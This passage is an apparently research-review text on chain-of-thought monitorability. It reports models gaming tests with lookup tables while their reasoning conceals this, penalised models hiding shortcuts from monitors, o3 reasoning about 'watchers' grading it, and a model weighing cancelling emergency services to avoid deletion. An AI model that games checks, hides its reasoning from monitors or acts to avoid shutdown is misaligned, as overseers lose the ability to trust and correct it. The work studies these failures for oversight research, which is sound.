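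Researchers also disagree about how common such text is. Some have read hundreds of chains from open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, without finding gibberish like this in ordinary use. Differences in how people run the models, such as the sampling temperature, may explain part of the disagreement. Temperature controls how often a model picks unlikely words, and DeepSeek lowered it from 1 to 0.7 in R1's last stage of reinforcement learning because higher values made the text incoherent.

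Roytburg and colleagues ranked models by how much their partial chains helped weaker models reach the right answer. R1 came third out of 12 and QwQ fourth, which seems hard to reconcile with Jose's scores. Both results could be right, because Roytburg and colleagues used only problems that all the large models had solved, and Jose found the least nonsense on easy questions. R1 and QwQ also write long, repetitive chains, so a reader who can't follow the reasoning in one passage may be able to follow it in another.

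### The vocabulary of o3 and GPT-5

OpenAI's o3 has produced some of the strangest text. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* quotes the phrase "they soared parted illusions overshadow marinade illusions" from one of o3's chains of thought. Every word is English, so the phrase would get the maximum score from a language-consistency reward.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) studies models' reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor them, and examines o3 at several points in its training. The excerpts it prints come from late in o3's capabilities training, before its safety training. They are clipped and ungrammatical but mostly possible to follow. In one, the model writes "Myself want to pass" while working out which answers will earn a good grade.

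Some ordinary words also changed meaning. During training, o3 used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and increasingly used them for systems that might be grading or overseeing it from outside the scenario. OpenAI needed extensive manual review to spot these terms, whereas "disclaim" and "illusions" stand out immediately when they appear in degenerate text. This is semantic drift in Lazaridou and colleagues' sense, and it may matter more for monitoring than the obvious nonsense, because a monitor that took "scoreboard" literally could miss that the model was reasoning about its grade.

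o3's long repetitions, such as "disclaim disclaim", may have a different cause from its shifted vocabulary. Versions of the model from before its safety training repeat themselves much less. If the later training caused the repetition, the most quoted examples of illegible reasoning are poor evidence about how rewarding correct answers affects legibility.

Related habits appear in GPT-5. The evaluation organisation METR, whose report OpenAI quotes, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was being tested but named the wrong testers, such as the AI safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI comments that this may not always be a mistake, because the model in OpenAI's own study seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (2025), METR checked 81 transcripts from that model and again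 found what it calls non-standard language. It found limited evidence that such language had become less frequent, but warns that the sample was very small. In one chain about programming problems, the model wrote that some stored solutions may be invalid because of "banned crates or code illusions". Crates are code packages in the programming language Rust, and "code illusions", which is not a standard term, may mean code that only appears to work.

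Language mixing has not steadily declined either. In one set of safety tests, 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in the English sentences around them.

### What developers reported in 2026

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". Anthropic has reported a modest decline in readability. *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses* quotes that model's system card, the safety report published with a release, which notes some increase in illegible thinking compared with other recent models. Most of it was not completely inscrutable, but some was so compressed that it was hard to follow. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) similarly describes the reasoning text of Claude Mythos 5 as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than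 that of prior models. The contrast Jose found between Claude and other models may therefore have narrowed, although dense notes are a milder problem than random words.

Chains can become harder to monitor without becoming harder to read, as Google DeepMind reported of Gemini 4 Argon. The same distinction applies to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines the decline in monitorability as the model's chains containing less incriminating information about its misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports no evidence of steganography (reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text), but that isn't a measure of how readable the chains are.

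The developers' remarks don't use a common scale, so they can't support a ranking of the latest models or a trend across companies.

### Training that outsiders cannot see

R1-Zero comes closest to a large model trained only on outcomes, but it could have learned patterns from other trained models' outputs before its own reinforcement learning began. DeepSeek says that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

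R1 is much further from an answer-only model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that its starting examples included chains from R1-Zero that human annotators had corrected. In the last 400 steps of R1's training, a separate safety model also scored the whole response, including the reasoning, so some of R1's rewards depended directly on the content of the chain.

For closed models, outsiders often learn about such influences late or not at all. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses training runs that accidentally let graders see the chains. Claude's readable chains are therefore weak evidence that answer-only rewards leave reasoning readable, since other training could have kept it that way. METR's account of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a similar limit, because METR did not verify OpenAI's assurance that no training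 had directly pressured the model to hide or obscure misaligned reasoning.

Models trained on the same kind of reward can also differ. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that training for correct answers sometimes makes chains of thought more informative about the model's computation, at least early in training. The effect depends strongly on how varied the training data are and whether they include instruction-following tasks. Comparing released models changes the data, the base model and the reward all at once.

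### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the odd text, and different ones may apply to different passages.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The text does useful work | Replacing it with filler lowers accuracy, especially on hard questions |
| It is left over from training | Removing it changes little, and a charge for length thins it out |
| The model inherited it from earlier models | The same odd words recur in successive models from one developer |
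| It consists of compressed notes | Readers can follow it once they know the task and the terms |

The main evidence that the illegible text is useful comes from Jose, who found that accuracy fell when the chains were cut and that illegible text became more common on hard questions. The private shorthand in the four-chain example, which spread because it was more reliable, would also fit this explanation. Jose also mentions steganography as a possibility, but garbled text would be a poor place to hide a message because any monitor can flag it.

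*Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* describes an experiment that rewarded a small model for solving mathematics problems with reasoning that people could not follow. In up to 4,000 training steps, the model's illegible reasoning never came close to the accuracy of very short legible reasoning. This supports the idea that a model can't easily develop a private code through small updates. According to the post, a larger model or much more training might succeed, so the result doesn't rule out useful illegible text in a model the size of R1.

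The second explanation is often called vestigial reasoning, by analogy with organs that no longer serve a purpose. Reinforcement learning normally gives every token in a successful chain the same credit, including tokens that contributed nothing. Suppose a model writes 16 chains for a question and eight are correct. A meaningless phrase appears in four of the 16, and three of those four are correct because the model tends to write the phrase when it rechecks its work. The rechecking earned the reward, but the update also makes the phrase more likely. If the phrase later becomes equally common in right and wrong chains, the reward stops making it more likely but doesn't make it less likely either.

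This mechanism lets the reward favour unreadable text that does not make the answer more probable, if that text accompanies something useful. This complicates the latent-variable account's prediction that the reward could not select such text.

In one small experiment, researchers rewarded a model for approving or rejecting loan applications according to a hidden rule, such as approving applicants of a certain nationality. The trained model wrote plausible reasons before each decision. When the researchers made it answer immediately, its decisions were much the same and only slightly less accurate, so by then it hardly needed its written reasoning. But the task was simple enough to do without such reasoning, unlike the hard questions on which Jose found the most nonsense. Unneeded reasoning also doesn't explain o3's "watchers" and "scoreboard" very well, since these words refer to something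 definite in the model's reasoning.

Inheritance could explain why "illusions" appeared in chains from both o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If a developer trains a new model on an older model's chains, the new one will learn the odd words along with the reasoning. The two models might instead share a base model, which could lead them to the same words independently. Jose's scores suggest that inheritance is partial at most, because smaller models trained on R1's outputs were more legible than R1. Inheritance also doesn't explain how the first model in the line acquired its vocabulary.

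The last explanation, that the text is compressed notes, fits many of the milder examples well. In one of METR's excerpts, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max writes "if Kyle incapacitated perhaps wipe stops". This is baffling without the test scenario, in which an executive called Kyle is about to delete the model and is in mortal danger, and the model can cancel the emergency services. In that context, the note plainly means that the deletion might not go ahead if Kyle can't act. The model did not cancel the emergency services in any of ten runs, but someone who knows the scenario can see from this chain that it considered a harmful option, which is the kind of information a monitor needs.

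DeepSeek V3.2, a later model trained with both a length penalty and a language-consistency reward, also writes more tersely as its reasoning goes on. In a logic puzzle about animals, it shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". Each abbreviation takes two tokens, while the full word takes one. One passage in this shorthand used 92 tokens and would have needed only 89 with the words written out. It therefore seems more likely that V3.2 was imitating the way people write quick notes than that it had invented a code to save tokens. If so, the human text it learned from was still shaping its reasoning.

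Knowing the task better or assuming that the model abbreviates does little to explain a phrase like "marinade illusions". The useful-work and leftover explanations make opposite predictions about what would happen if someone replaced such passages with filler. Researchers can run that test on open models such as R1-Zero and QwQ, but testing o3 would require OpenAI's cooperation because outside users can't edit the model's hidden chains.

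## Hints and test cases that the chain does not mention

Readers can easily spot a phrase like "marinade illusions", but to notice that a fluent chain has left out the real reason for an answer, they would have to know that reason already. Researchers therefore supply a reason themselves. They add a hint to the question, see whether it changes the answer, and check whether the chain mentions it.

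### How a hint test works

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sets the test up in a typical way.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Pick one of the other options at random, and ask again with a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C" in front of the question.
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switches to the professor's answer.
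4. Count how many of those chains admit the professor's influence.

The admission rate is the share of switched answers whose chains acknowledge the hint. In the pen problem, the test would detect a model that copied the teacher's guess of 8 dollars and presented it as the result of its own arithmetic.

Some switches to the hinted answer have nothing to do with the hint. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions twice without a hint, and its answer changes on 90 of them. About 30 of those changes would be to whichever wrong option a tester had picked. If the model switches to the hinted option on 100 questions when the hint is added, about 30 of those switches may be the same random variation. A model that mentioned the hint every time the hint changed its answer would then score only about 70%.

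Results also depend on what counts as an admission. A model may write that the professor thinks the answer is C but that it should think for itself, and then choose C for no clear reason. A keyword search would count this chain as faithful, but a stricter judge would not.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that the test can also be too harsh, because a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's suggestion might make the model look harder at option C, find a sound argument for it, and answer C because of that argument. The hint would then have influenced the answer through the chain, so the chain could satisfy Jia and colleagues' definition of completeness without mentioning the professor. Knowing about the professor would still help a monitor, because a hint towards B might have led the model to an equally persuasive argument for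 B.

### What the tests have found

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 gave models worked examples whose correct options followed a pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted accordingly, but their chains never mentioned the cause.

Chen and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models in 2025, adding six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU and GPQA. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

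Chen and colleagues also found that training on outcomes modestly increased how often models admitted using hints, before the gains levelled off. But when reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Young takes this as a sign that outcome training actively separates what a model does from what it writes. That slightly overstates the result, because a rate that stays below 2% shows that the reward failed to create a habit of admitting shortcuts, not that it destroyed an existing one.

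Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hint. Admission rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. All 12 models had some form of reinforcement learning, so this spread suggests that other parts of training matter a great deal.

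Admission rates also depend on the kind of hint. Averaged over the models, they were lowest for consistency hints (35.5%) and hints that appealed to someone's opinion (53.9%). Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps a model is more likely to mention a hint that conflicts with its own working than one that agrees with it. A single admission rate for R1 is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the hints.

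The admission rate is also uncertain because it depends on how the chains are classified. Young classified the same 10,276 chains with three methods, and the overall rate differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints that appealed to an opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than expected by chance.

These tests also don't cover every kind of shortcut. Most of the hints give away the answer, so a model can use them without working anything out. *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* compared simple hints with hints that require computation, across 11 models from six families. The rate at which models followed hints without mentioning them was well above the baseline for simple hints, but near it for complex ones. This supports earlier work by Emmons and colleagues, and fits the argument that a model can compute only so much without writing, so a shortcut with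 many steps tends to show up in the chain.

### Measuring a shortcut without planting it

A hint test can find only the shortcut that the tester thought of. Jia and colleagues designed measures to work for any question, based on sufficiency, completeness and necessity. As before, x is the question, z is the chain, and a is the model's own answer.

Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency with the entropy H_q(a|z), where q is a second model that predicts the answer a from the chain z alone. They use a second model because the one that wrote the chain might extract the answer from it in a way that no other reader could.

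The next two measures use masking, which stops the answer tokens from attending to part of the earlier text. With the question masked, the model's answer distribution becomes p(a|z), and with the chain masked it becomes p(a|x). The measures compare each of these with the ordinary distribution:

completeness: KL(p(a|x,z) ‖ p(a|z)), which should be low;

necessity: KL(p(a|x,z) ‖ p(a|x)), which should be high.

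Suppose a model that follows the teacher in the pen problem gives 8 a probability of 0.98. Masking the question hides the guess, and the model then gives 8 and 9 a probability of 0.5 each. The first divergence is about 0.6 nats, which shows that the chain has left something out. With the chain masked instead, the model still gives 8 a probability of 0.97. The second divergence is about 0.002 nats, so the model hardly needs the chain.

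The last two measures use gradients to estimate how strongly a tiny change to each token's embedding (the vector that represents the token inside the model) would affect the loss on the answer. The share of this sensitivity that falls on the question's tokens measures reliance on a direct route, and the share on the chain's tokens measures necessity.

Jia and colleagues checked these measures on Qwen3-8B, which had acknowledged hints at a rate of 89.4%, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, which had done so at a rate of 54.3%. Those rates came from GPQA questions, with four language models judging whether the hints were acknowledged. Only the entropy and gradient measures also ranked Qwen above DeepSeek. Masking the chain reversed the order because it changed Qwen's answers less.

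That reversal may occur because a chain that openly repeats the professor's suggestion contains much the same information as the prompt. Without the chain, the model can still read the suggestion in the prompt and follow it, so an honest chain looks unnecessary.

Masking the question has a different weakness: when a model is nearly certain of its answer, the divergence can vary even though the effect on the answer is practically the same. If masking cuts the answer's probability from almost 1 to one in ten thousand, the divergence is about 9.2 nats. If it cuts the probability to one in a million, the divergence is about 13.8 nats, which is 50% larger, although the answer changes practically every time in both cases. Jia and colleagues found that this measure varied with the model's certainty on one of their trained models, while the gradient measure was much steadier, so they rely mainly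 on gradients.

Two models provide weak support for that choice, because a measure unrelated to faithfulness would still rank two models correctly half the time. The gradient formulas also sum sensitivity over tokens without correcting for length. If every token mattered equally, and leaving aside the answer's own tokens, a 100-token chain after a 100-token question would get half the total, and a 900-token chain would get 90% without being more faithful. Jia and colleagues call the measures diagnostics, not definitive causal tests.

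### Arithmetic with a professor's guess

The first training task gives a small model a shortcut. Gemma3-1B, which has about a billion parameters, solves multiplication and division problems that come with the line "A Stanford professor guessed" followed by a number. The number is right 75% of the time. The model earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and the chain does not affect the reward.

A model that always copies the professor's answer gets an average reward of 0.75. Copying therefore gets more reward than calculating for any model that would solve fewer than three-quarters of the problems on its own, and the reward is no higher if the model admits to copying.

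Under ordinary GRPO training, accuracy levelled off near 75%. The model followed wrong guesses more often as training went on, while the share of chains that contained the professor's number stayed low and unstable. Jia and colleagues conclude that the model learned the shortcut without learning to mention it.

The mention rate is a rough measure here. When the professor is right, a model that calculates the answer in its chain also writes the professor's number, so a model that ignored every hint and calculated perfectly could still have a mention rate of 75%. An increase in the rate might mean that the model is more honest about the hint, or that it writes out more arithmetic.

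A second experiment gets closer to cause and effect. Jia and colleagues changed the professor's number, for example by doubling it or flipping its sign, either in the prompt or in the chain. They then compared how far each edit shifted the answer distribution:

(shift from chain edit − shift from prompt edit) / (sum of the two shifts).

If editing the chain shifts the distribution by 0.3 nats and editing the prompt shifts it by 0.9, the score is −0.5. Scores fell further below zero as ordinary training continued, so the answer depended increasingly on the number in the prompt relative to the number in the chain. This is the clearest sign in the experiment that rewarding answers alone made the chains less faithful, and it doesn't require anyone to judge what counts as a mention.

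### Programs that memorise the tests

In the second task, Gemma3-4B receives a faulty program and several tests that the program must pass. The model can solve the task honestly by repairing the program, or take a shortcut by writing a lookup table that returns the expected output for each test's input without computing anything. The reward depends only on the visible tests, but Jia and colleagues also ran hidden tests that a lookup table would fail.

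The pass rate on the visible tests quickly approached 100%, while the rate on the hidden tests levelled off at around 32%, and lookup tables became more common as training progressed. Under ordinary training, the chains almost never revealed the tables. In one example, the program was supposed to find a small pattern inside a larger grid. The chain contains repeated complaints that the code doesn't handle empty input or invalid dimensions, and a recommendation to use a sliding window to compare parts of the grid. The program that follows has no sliding window, only the eight visible tests and their answers, although the prompt included explicit instructions not to do this.

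A reviewer who looked at the finished program would notice the table immediately, even without reading the chain. The experiment matters more as a model of shortcuts that leave no obvious trace in the output.

### Four changes to the training update

Many attempts to make chains more faithful reward the model for better chains. Jia and colleagues kept the usual reward but changed how the trainer uses it to adjust the model's parameters. In each of their four methods, the model still has the question when it writes its chains and answers.

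The *update mask* stops the answer tokens from attending to the prompt while the trainer computes the update. This trains the model to answer from the chain, although it can still attend to the prompt in normal use.

The *gradient mask* lets the answer tokens attend to the prompt but blocks gradients through that attention. Training therefore cannot directly strengthen attention from the answer tokens to the hint.

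*CoT Gradient* leaves all attention intact but lets only the chain's tokens contribute to weight updates. The answer's score still affects training, but only through the computation at those tokens.

*FACT* (faithfulness-adversarial CoT training) finds a small change to the model's internal representation of the prompt that makes the answer and chain hardest to predict. It computes the training update with that change applied, so that fine details of the prompt become less reliable cues.

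The table summarises the effects on the first two tasks, which Jia and colleagues report mostly as curves.

| Update | Chains containing the professor's number | Accuracy when the professor is wrong | Lookup tables that also appear in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Few, and unstable | Low | Almost none |
| Update mask | Many more | Well below CoT Gradient | Many more |
| Gradient mask | Many more | Well below CoT Gradient | Almost none |
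| CoT Gradient | Many more | Substantially the highest | Many more, and the most stable |
| FACT | Many more | Well below CoT Gradient | Many more, but less stable |

CoT Gradient did best overall. On arithmetic, it made the model rely less on the hint and mention it more often. On code, it only made the shortcut more visible, because lookup tables became more common under every method and no method raised the hidden-test score. Experiments with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model showed the same pattern.

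For the code task, a chain counts as disclosing the shortcut if the lookup table also appears in it. One of the altered models describes the program's real faults, announces a corrected version, and then writes out the table inside its chain. A monitor would see the table, but the words around it are misleading. Jia and colleagues also had a language model judge whether the chain explicitly revealed the strategy, and CoT Gradient came close to complete disclosure on that check too.

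The two masks also block hints less completely than they seem to. A model's internal representation of each chain token already contains information from the prompt, because the chain tokens attended to it. When the answer attends to the chain, it can pick up a hint even if no word of the chain mentions it. Hiding the question entirely from the answering step, as Markovian training does, would prevent this. The masks also require resources that grow with the square of the text's length, and Jia and colleagues could not use them on their largest mathematics runs.

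### A model that never saw a hint in training

Both tasks so far included a shortcut and rewarded the model for taking it. The third experiment is closer to ordinary practice. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 17,000 mathematics problems with a correctness reward and no hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 held-out problems.

As ordinary training went on, a smaller share of the chains that followed a hint included an explicit acknowledgment of it. With CoT Gradient, that share held steady, and about 90% of the chains that followed a hint contained the hinted number. The two versions were equally accurate on problems without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often.

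The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that follows the hint gives the hinted number as its answer, so any chain that states its answer contains that number. The explicit admissions are better evidence, and on that measure CoT Gradient's advantage is that it prevented a decline.

The decline under ordinary training is harder to dismiss, and it seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' finding that outcome training raised admissions for a while. The two experiments started from different models, and Chen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions while Jia and colleagues used numerical ones. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that the effect of such training on chains depends on the mix of training data, so admissions could plausibly rise in one set-up and fall in another. A correctness reward does not favour admissions that don't help the model answer, so whether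 they become more or less common depends on what else the model is learning.

### Google's accidental penalty

Penalising the chain itself does give the model an incentive to drop the admission. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google did this by accident, when a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

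Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives measurements from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the chains, but features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

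A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown the problem shrinking by more than half while it was actually growing. The drop in those words also overstates how many shortcuts the chains stopped mentioning. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from about 89 to 80. The model evidently used far fewer suspicious words even in many of the chains that still discussed a shortcut.

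Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, and the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before. So the penalty on the reasoning, rather than optimising answers alone, probably made the model stop mentioning shortcuts in the other run.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a shortcut always produces one, and an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time. If the trainer subtracts 0.5 when the chain mentions a shortcut, a mentioned shortcut earns 0.5, an honest attempt averages 0.3, and an unmentioned shortcut earns 1. Raising the penalty to 0.9 reduces the reward for a mentioned shortcut to 0.1, less than an honest attempt averages, but an unmentioned shortcut still earns 1. The penalty can work as intended only if the model finds it hard to take a shortcut without writing about it.

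Some models could probably leave shortcuts out of their chains easily. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on a test of how well models can control what they write in their chains, and that Gemini models generally do better on it than OpenAI's. This doesn't show that Gemini models would hide shortcuts, but they may need less training to learn how.

### Length penalties

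Developers also put pressure on chains to be short, because long ones cost money. *Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, lists length penalties among the reasons to expect chains to become less useful for monitoring, along with accidental pressure of the kind Google described. A model penalized for length might well shorten its chain by leaving out its real reasons.

One experiment found the opposite. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics problems. Wrong answers received no reward, and the reward for a correct answer shrank as the response got longer relative to the model's other correct responses. With the strongest length penalty, the reward for a correct answer was 0.8 at average length, 0.89 at one standard deviation shorter, and 0.71 at one standard deviation longer.

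They then ran hint tests on 5,000 MMLU questions and counted a chain as faithful only if the model gave the hint as a reason for its answer. Faithfulness rose with the strength of the penalty and with the amount of training. Shorter chains were more faithful to begin with, but that explained only about 40% of the rise. The penalised models were also more faithful when they compared chains of the same length. When asked afterwards whether the hint had influenced them, the penalised models were more likely to say yes.

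*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* had earlier reported that length penalties made chains less faithful. Its method was to search for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", so any mention of the hint counted. The later researchers got nearly the same results when they used that method on the same models, but the trend reversed when they instead asked a language model whether the chain presented the hint as a reason. Admission rates also changed considerably when they moved the hint from the start of the prompt to the middle or the end.

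Both results could be correct, given what each study counted. A model penalised for length may drop the polite sentence in which it notes the professor's view and promises to think independently, which reduces mentions of the hint. It may also drop the invented derivation and just write that the professor is probably right, which increases honest mentions. The latent-variable account predicts that a length penalty will shorten a chain the model doesn't need, but it doesn't predict which parts the model will drop first.

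The penalty also reduced accuracy when the researchers gave Qwen3-4B a long text with one spelling mistake and asked how many mistakes it contained. The original model went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training with the penalty, it was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had only considered the text a paragraph at a time. Its chain described this quicker method accurately, so a reader could still see what had gone wrong.

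### The argument for leaving the chain unrewarded

Many researchers conclude that trainers should score what a model does but not its chain. Scoring the chain risks losing a useful way to catch cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had another language model read the chains of OpenAI's o3-mini as it worked on programming tasks. This could catch cheating far more effectively than watching only o3-mini's actions and outputs. Even GPT-4o, a weaker model, could act as the monitor.

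*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that OpenAI used such a monitor in training in 2025 and penalised whatever the monitor caught. The model could learn to write chains that still contained bad behaviour but no longer alerted the monitor. OpenAI therefore proposed training only against monitors that see the output but not the chain. Google draws the same lesson from its accident, and does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

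Defenders of this policy don't need to believe that answer-only rewards encourage honesty. One of them compares faithfulness with grammar. A correctness reward does little to favour good grammar, yet most models' chains are grammatical, because pretraining made them so and the reward gives no incentive to change that. On hard problems, there may be more reason to expect informative chains than grammatical ones, since the model uses the chain's content to reach the answer and could do so without the grammar.

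The comparison gives good reason to think that an unrewarded property need not disappear. It applies less well to admissions of a shortcut, which are less deeply ingrained than grammar and don't help the model get the answer. In Jia and colleagues' code task, the model hid nearly all of its lookup tables even though nobody penalised its chains. In Google's run, the model still discussed almost two-thirds of its shortcuts after being penalised for doing so. The two models and tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but the habits a model brings to training seem to matter at least as much as whether the reward covers the chain.

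*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training on outputs alone can make chains of thought less revealing in two ways. First, a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise and produce safe-looking chains, since the same network generates both. Second, the output depends on the chain before it, so a safe-looking chain may make a safe-looking output more likely. Training would then reinforce such chains even though it never scores them.

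The second mechanism follows from the gradient identity, which weights each chain by how likely it is to lead to the rewarded output. Suppose a chain that openly plans a shortcut leads to an acceptable-looking output 40% of the time, and a bland chain does so 80% of the time. Each exact update, as in the four-chain example, would then double the odds of the bland chain relative to the open one. The paper proposes a remedy for each mechanism and reports that the two remedies improve the trade-off between task performance and how much the chains reveal.

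There is also a case for rewarding the chain more, provided the reward is for sound steps. In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue from theory that outcome rewards push models towards shortcuts whenever the training data allow them, because gradient descent favours simple solutions. They add that more data of the same kind may not help, but that rewarding each step of the reasoning rules the shortcuts out. In the arithmetic task, a step-by-step reward would make it hard to get full marks by copying the professor.

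But rewarding good-looking steps also rewards the model for writing good steps that it doesn't use. It could copy the professor's number and supply a valid derivation whenever it can find one, and the grader couldn't tell. Step rewards are therefore safest where the answer depends on the steps, and Jia and colleagues' changes are meant to strengthen that dependence. Because those changes don't alter the reward, trainers could combine them with either policy. So far, though, Jia and colleagues have tried them only on models of up to 12 billion parameters and on shortcuts they knew about in advance.

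## Markovian training: answering from the chain alone

A model that can see the question while it answers can ignore its chain. Jia and colleagues' masks discourage this only while the trainer computes an update. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) have the model read the question and write a chain, then answer from the chain alone, both in training and in use. They call the method Markovian after Markov processes, in which the next step depends only on the current state.

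### One symbol fewer in the objective

The average log-probability objective rewards a chain z by ln p(y|x,z). Markovian training drops x, the question. The full reward is

R = ln π(y|z) − ln π′(y|z′),

where π is the model in training and z is its chain, while π′ and z′ belong to a frozen copy of the untrained model. If the trained model gives the answer a probability of 0.5 after its chain and the untrained one gives it 0.01, the reward is ln 50, or about 3.9.

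The baseline makes progress easy to track but cancels out of the updates, as RLPR's subtracted score does when the trainer compares only chains for the same question. As with the other log-probability rewards, each update also directly trains the model to give the reference answer after the chain it has written.

A model that cannot see the question when it answers has to use its chain. Otherwise, it would have to give the same answer to every question. Chains also cannot shrink to almost nothing the way they did in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' work, because a model with an empty chain could only guess.

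In the pen problem, a model could write the same sentence about four groups of three and then answer 8 or 9, depending on what the teacher had guessed. A Markovian model can't do this, because the same sentence always leads to the same answer probabilities. To follow a guess of 9, it has to put something in the chain that points to 9. But it still sees the teacher's guess while it writes the chain, so it can write "the pens cost 9 dollars" without mentioning the teacher.

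The objective still permits private codes, because the relabelling proof also holds without the question. Viteri and colleagues rely on a KL penalty to discourage them. Its coefficient is 0.1, a hundred times the one Tang and colleagues use. In the four-chain example, a penalty of this size would keep the honest derivation about five times as common as the private shorthand under a log-probability reward. The penalty may be weaker in practice, because the trainer divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation, which makes the penalty count for less when the chains all score alike.

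Viteri and colleagues also cap the length of the chain. The cap matters most in a task where the model reads 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article, writes a chain of at most 50, and predicts the article's next 100 tokens from the chain. The chain is too short to hold the passage the model has to predict. On question-answering tasks the answer fits easily into the chain, but they argue that the model can't work out the answer while reading the question, so it has to reason in the chain. This argument is convincing for a sum of fifteen numbers, but much less so for a multiple-choice question whose answer the model already knows.

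### The cost in accuracy

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The "question visible" model had the same training, except that it could still see the question when it answered.

| Test | Untrained | Question visible | Question hidden | Chain limit (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% | 100 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% | 50 |
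| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% | 150 |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% | 50 |
| Sums of fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% | 150 |

Hiding the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average, but nearly all of the drop came from GSM8K and MMLU. The other differences are within the margin of error for tests of this size. The drop may be largest on MMLU because a chain has to include the relevant parts of the question and its four options before it can add any reasoning.

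Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the training algorithm rather than from hiding the question. When Viteri and colleagues left out the direct training on the answer, the model with the hidden question scored 62.2% on GSM8K, almost as high as the model that could see the question. However, the same change lowered MMLU accuracy to 46.6%. On Wikipedia, the model that saw only its own 50-token chain predicted the text better than the one that also saw the original passage, so its advantage can't have come from having more information.

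The large improvements over the untrained model are also less impressive than they look. The untrained model scored below the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU. In a printed example, it uses its whole allowance on general advice about how to do a sum, such as adding the numbers in groups of two or three, and never starts adding. Much of the improvement probably came from learning to reach an answer within the limit. Qwen3 4B made a similarly large improvement on GSM8K, from 13.0% to 71.6%, but it never learned to do the sums, scoring 0.5% on them at the end of training.

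### Damaging the chain

If a model depends on its chain, damaging the chain should make its answers worse. Viteri and colleagues deleted random tokens, replaced characters or digits, and cut text from the beginning or the end, at five levels of severity from 20% to 100%. They then compared how much this hurt the two trained models' answers.

On Wikipedia, damaging the chain reduced the log-probability of the correct continuation more for the Markovian model than for its counterpart, by 0.24 nats at the mildest level and 0.98 at the most severe. On the question-answering tests, damage lowered the Markovian model's accuracy by 25.0 percentage points more than its counterpart's on ARC, 11.2 more on SVAMP, 5.3 more on GSM8K and 4.4 more on MMLU. On the arithmetic problems, the Markovian model's accuracy fell by 1.5 points less.

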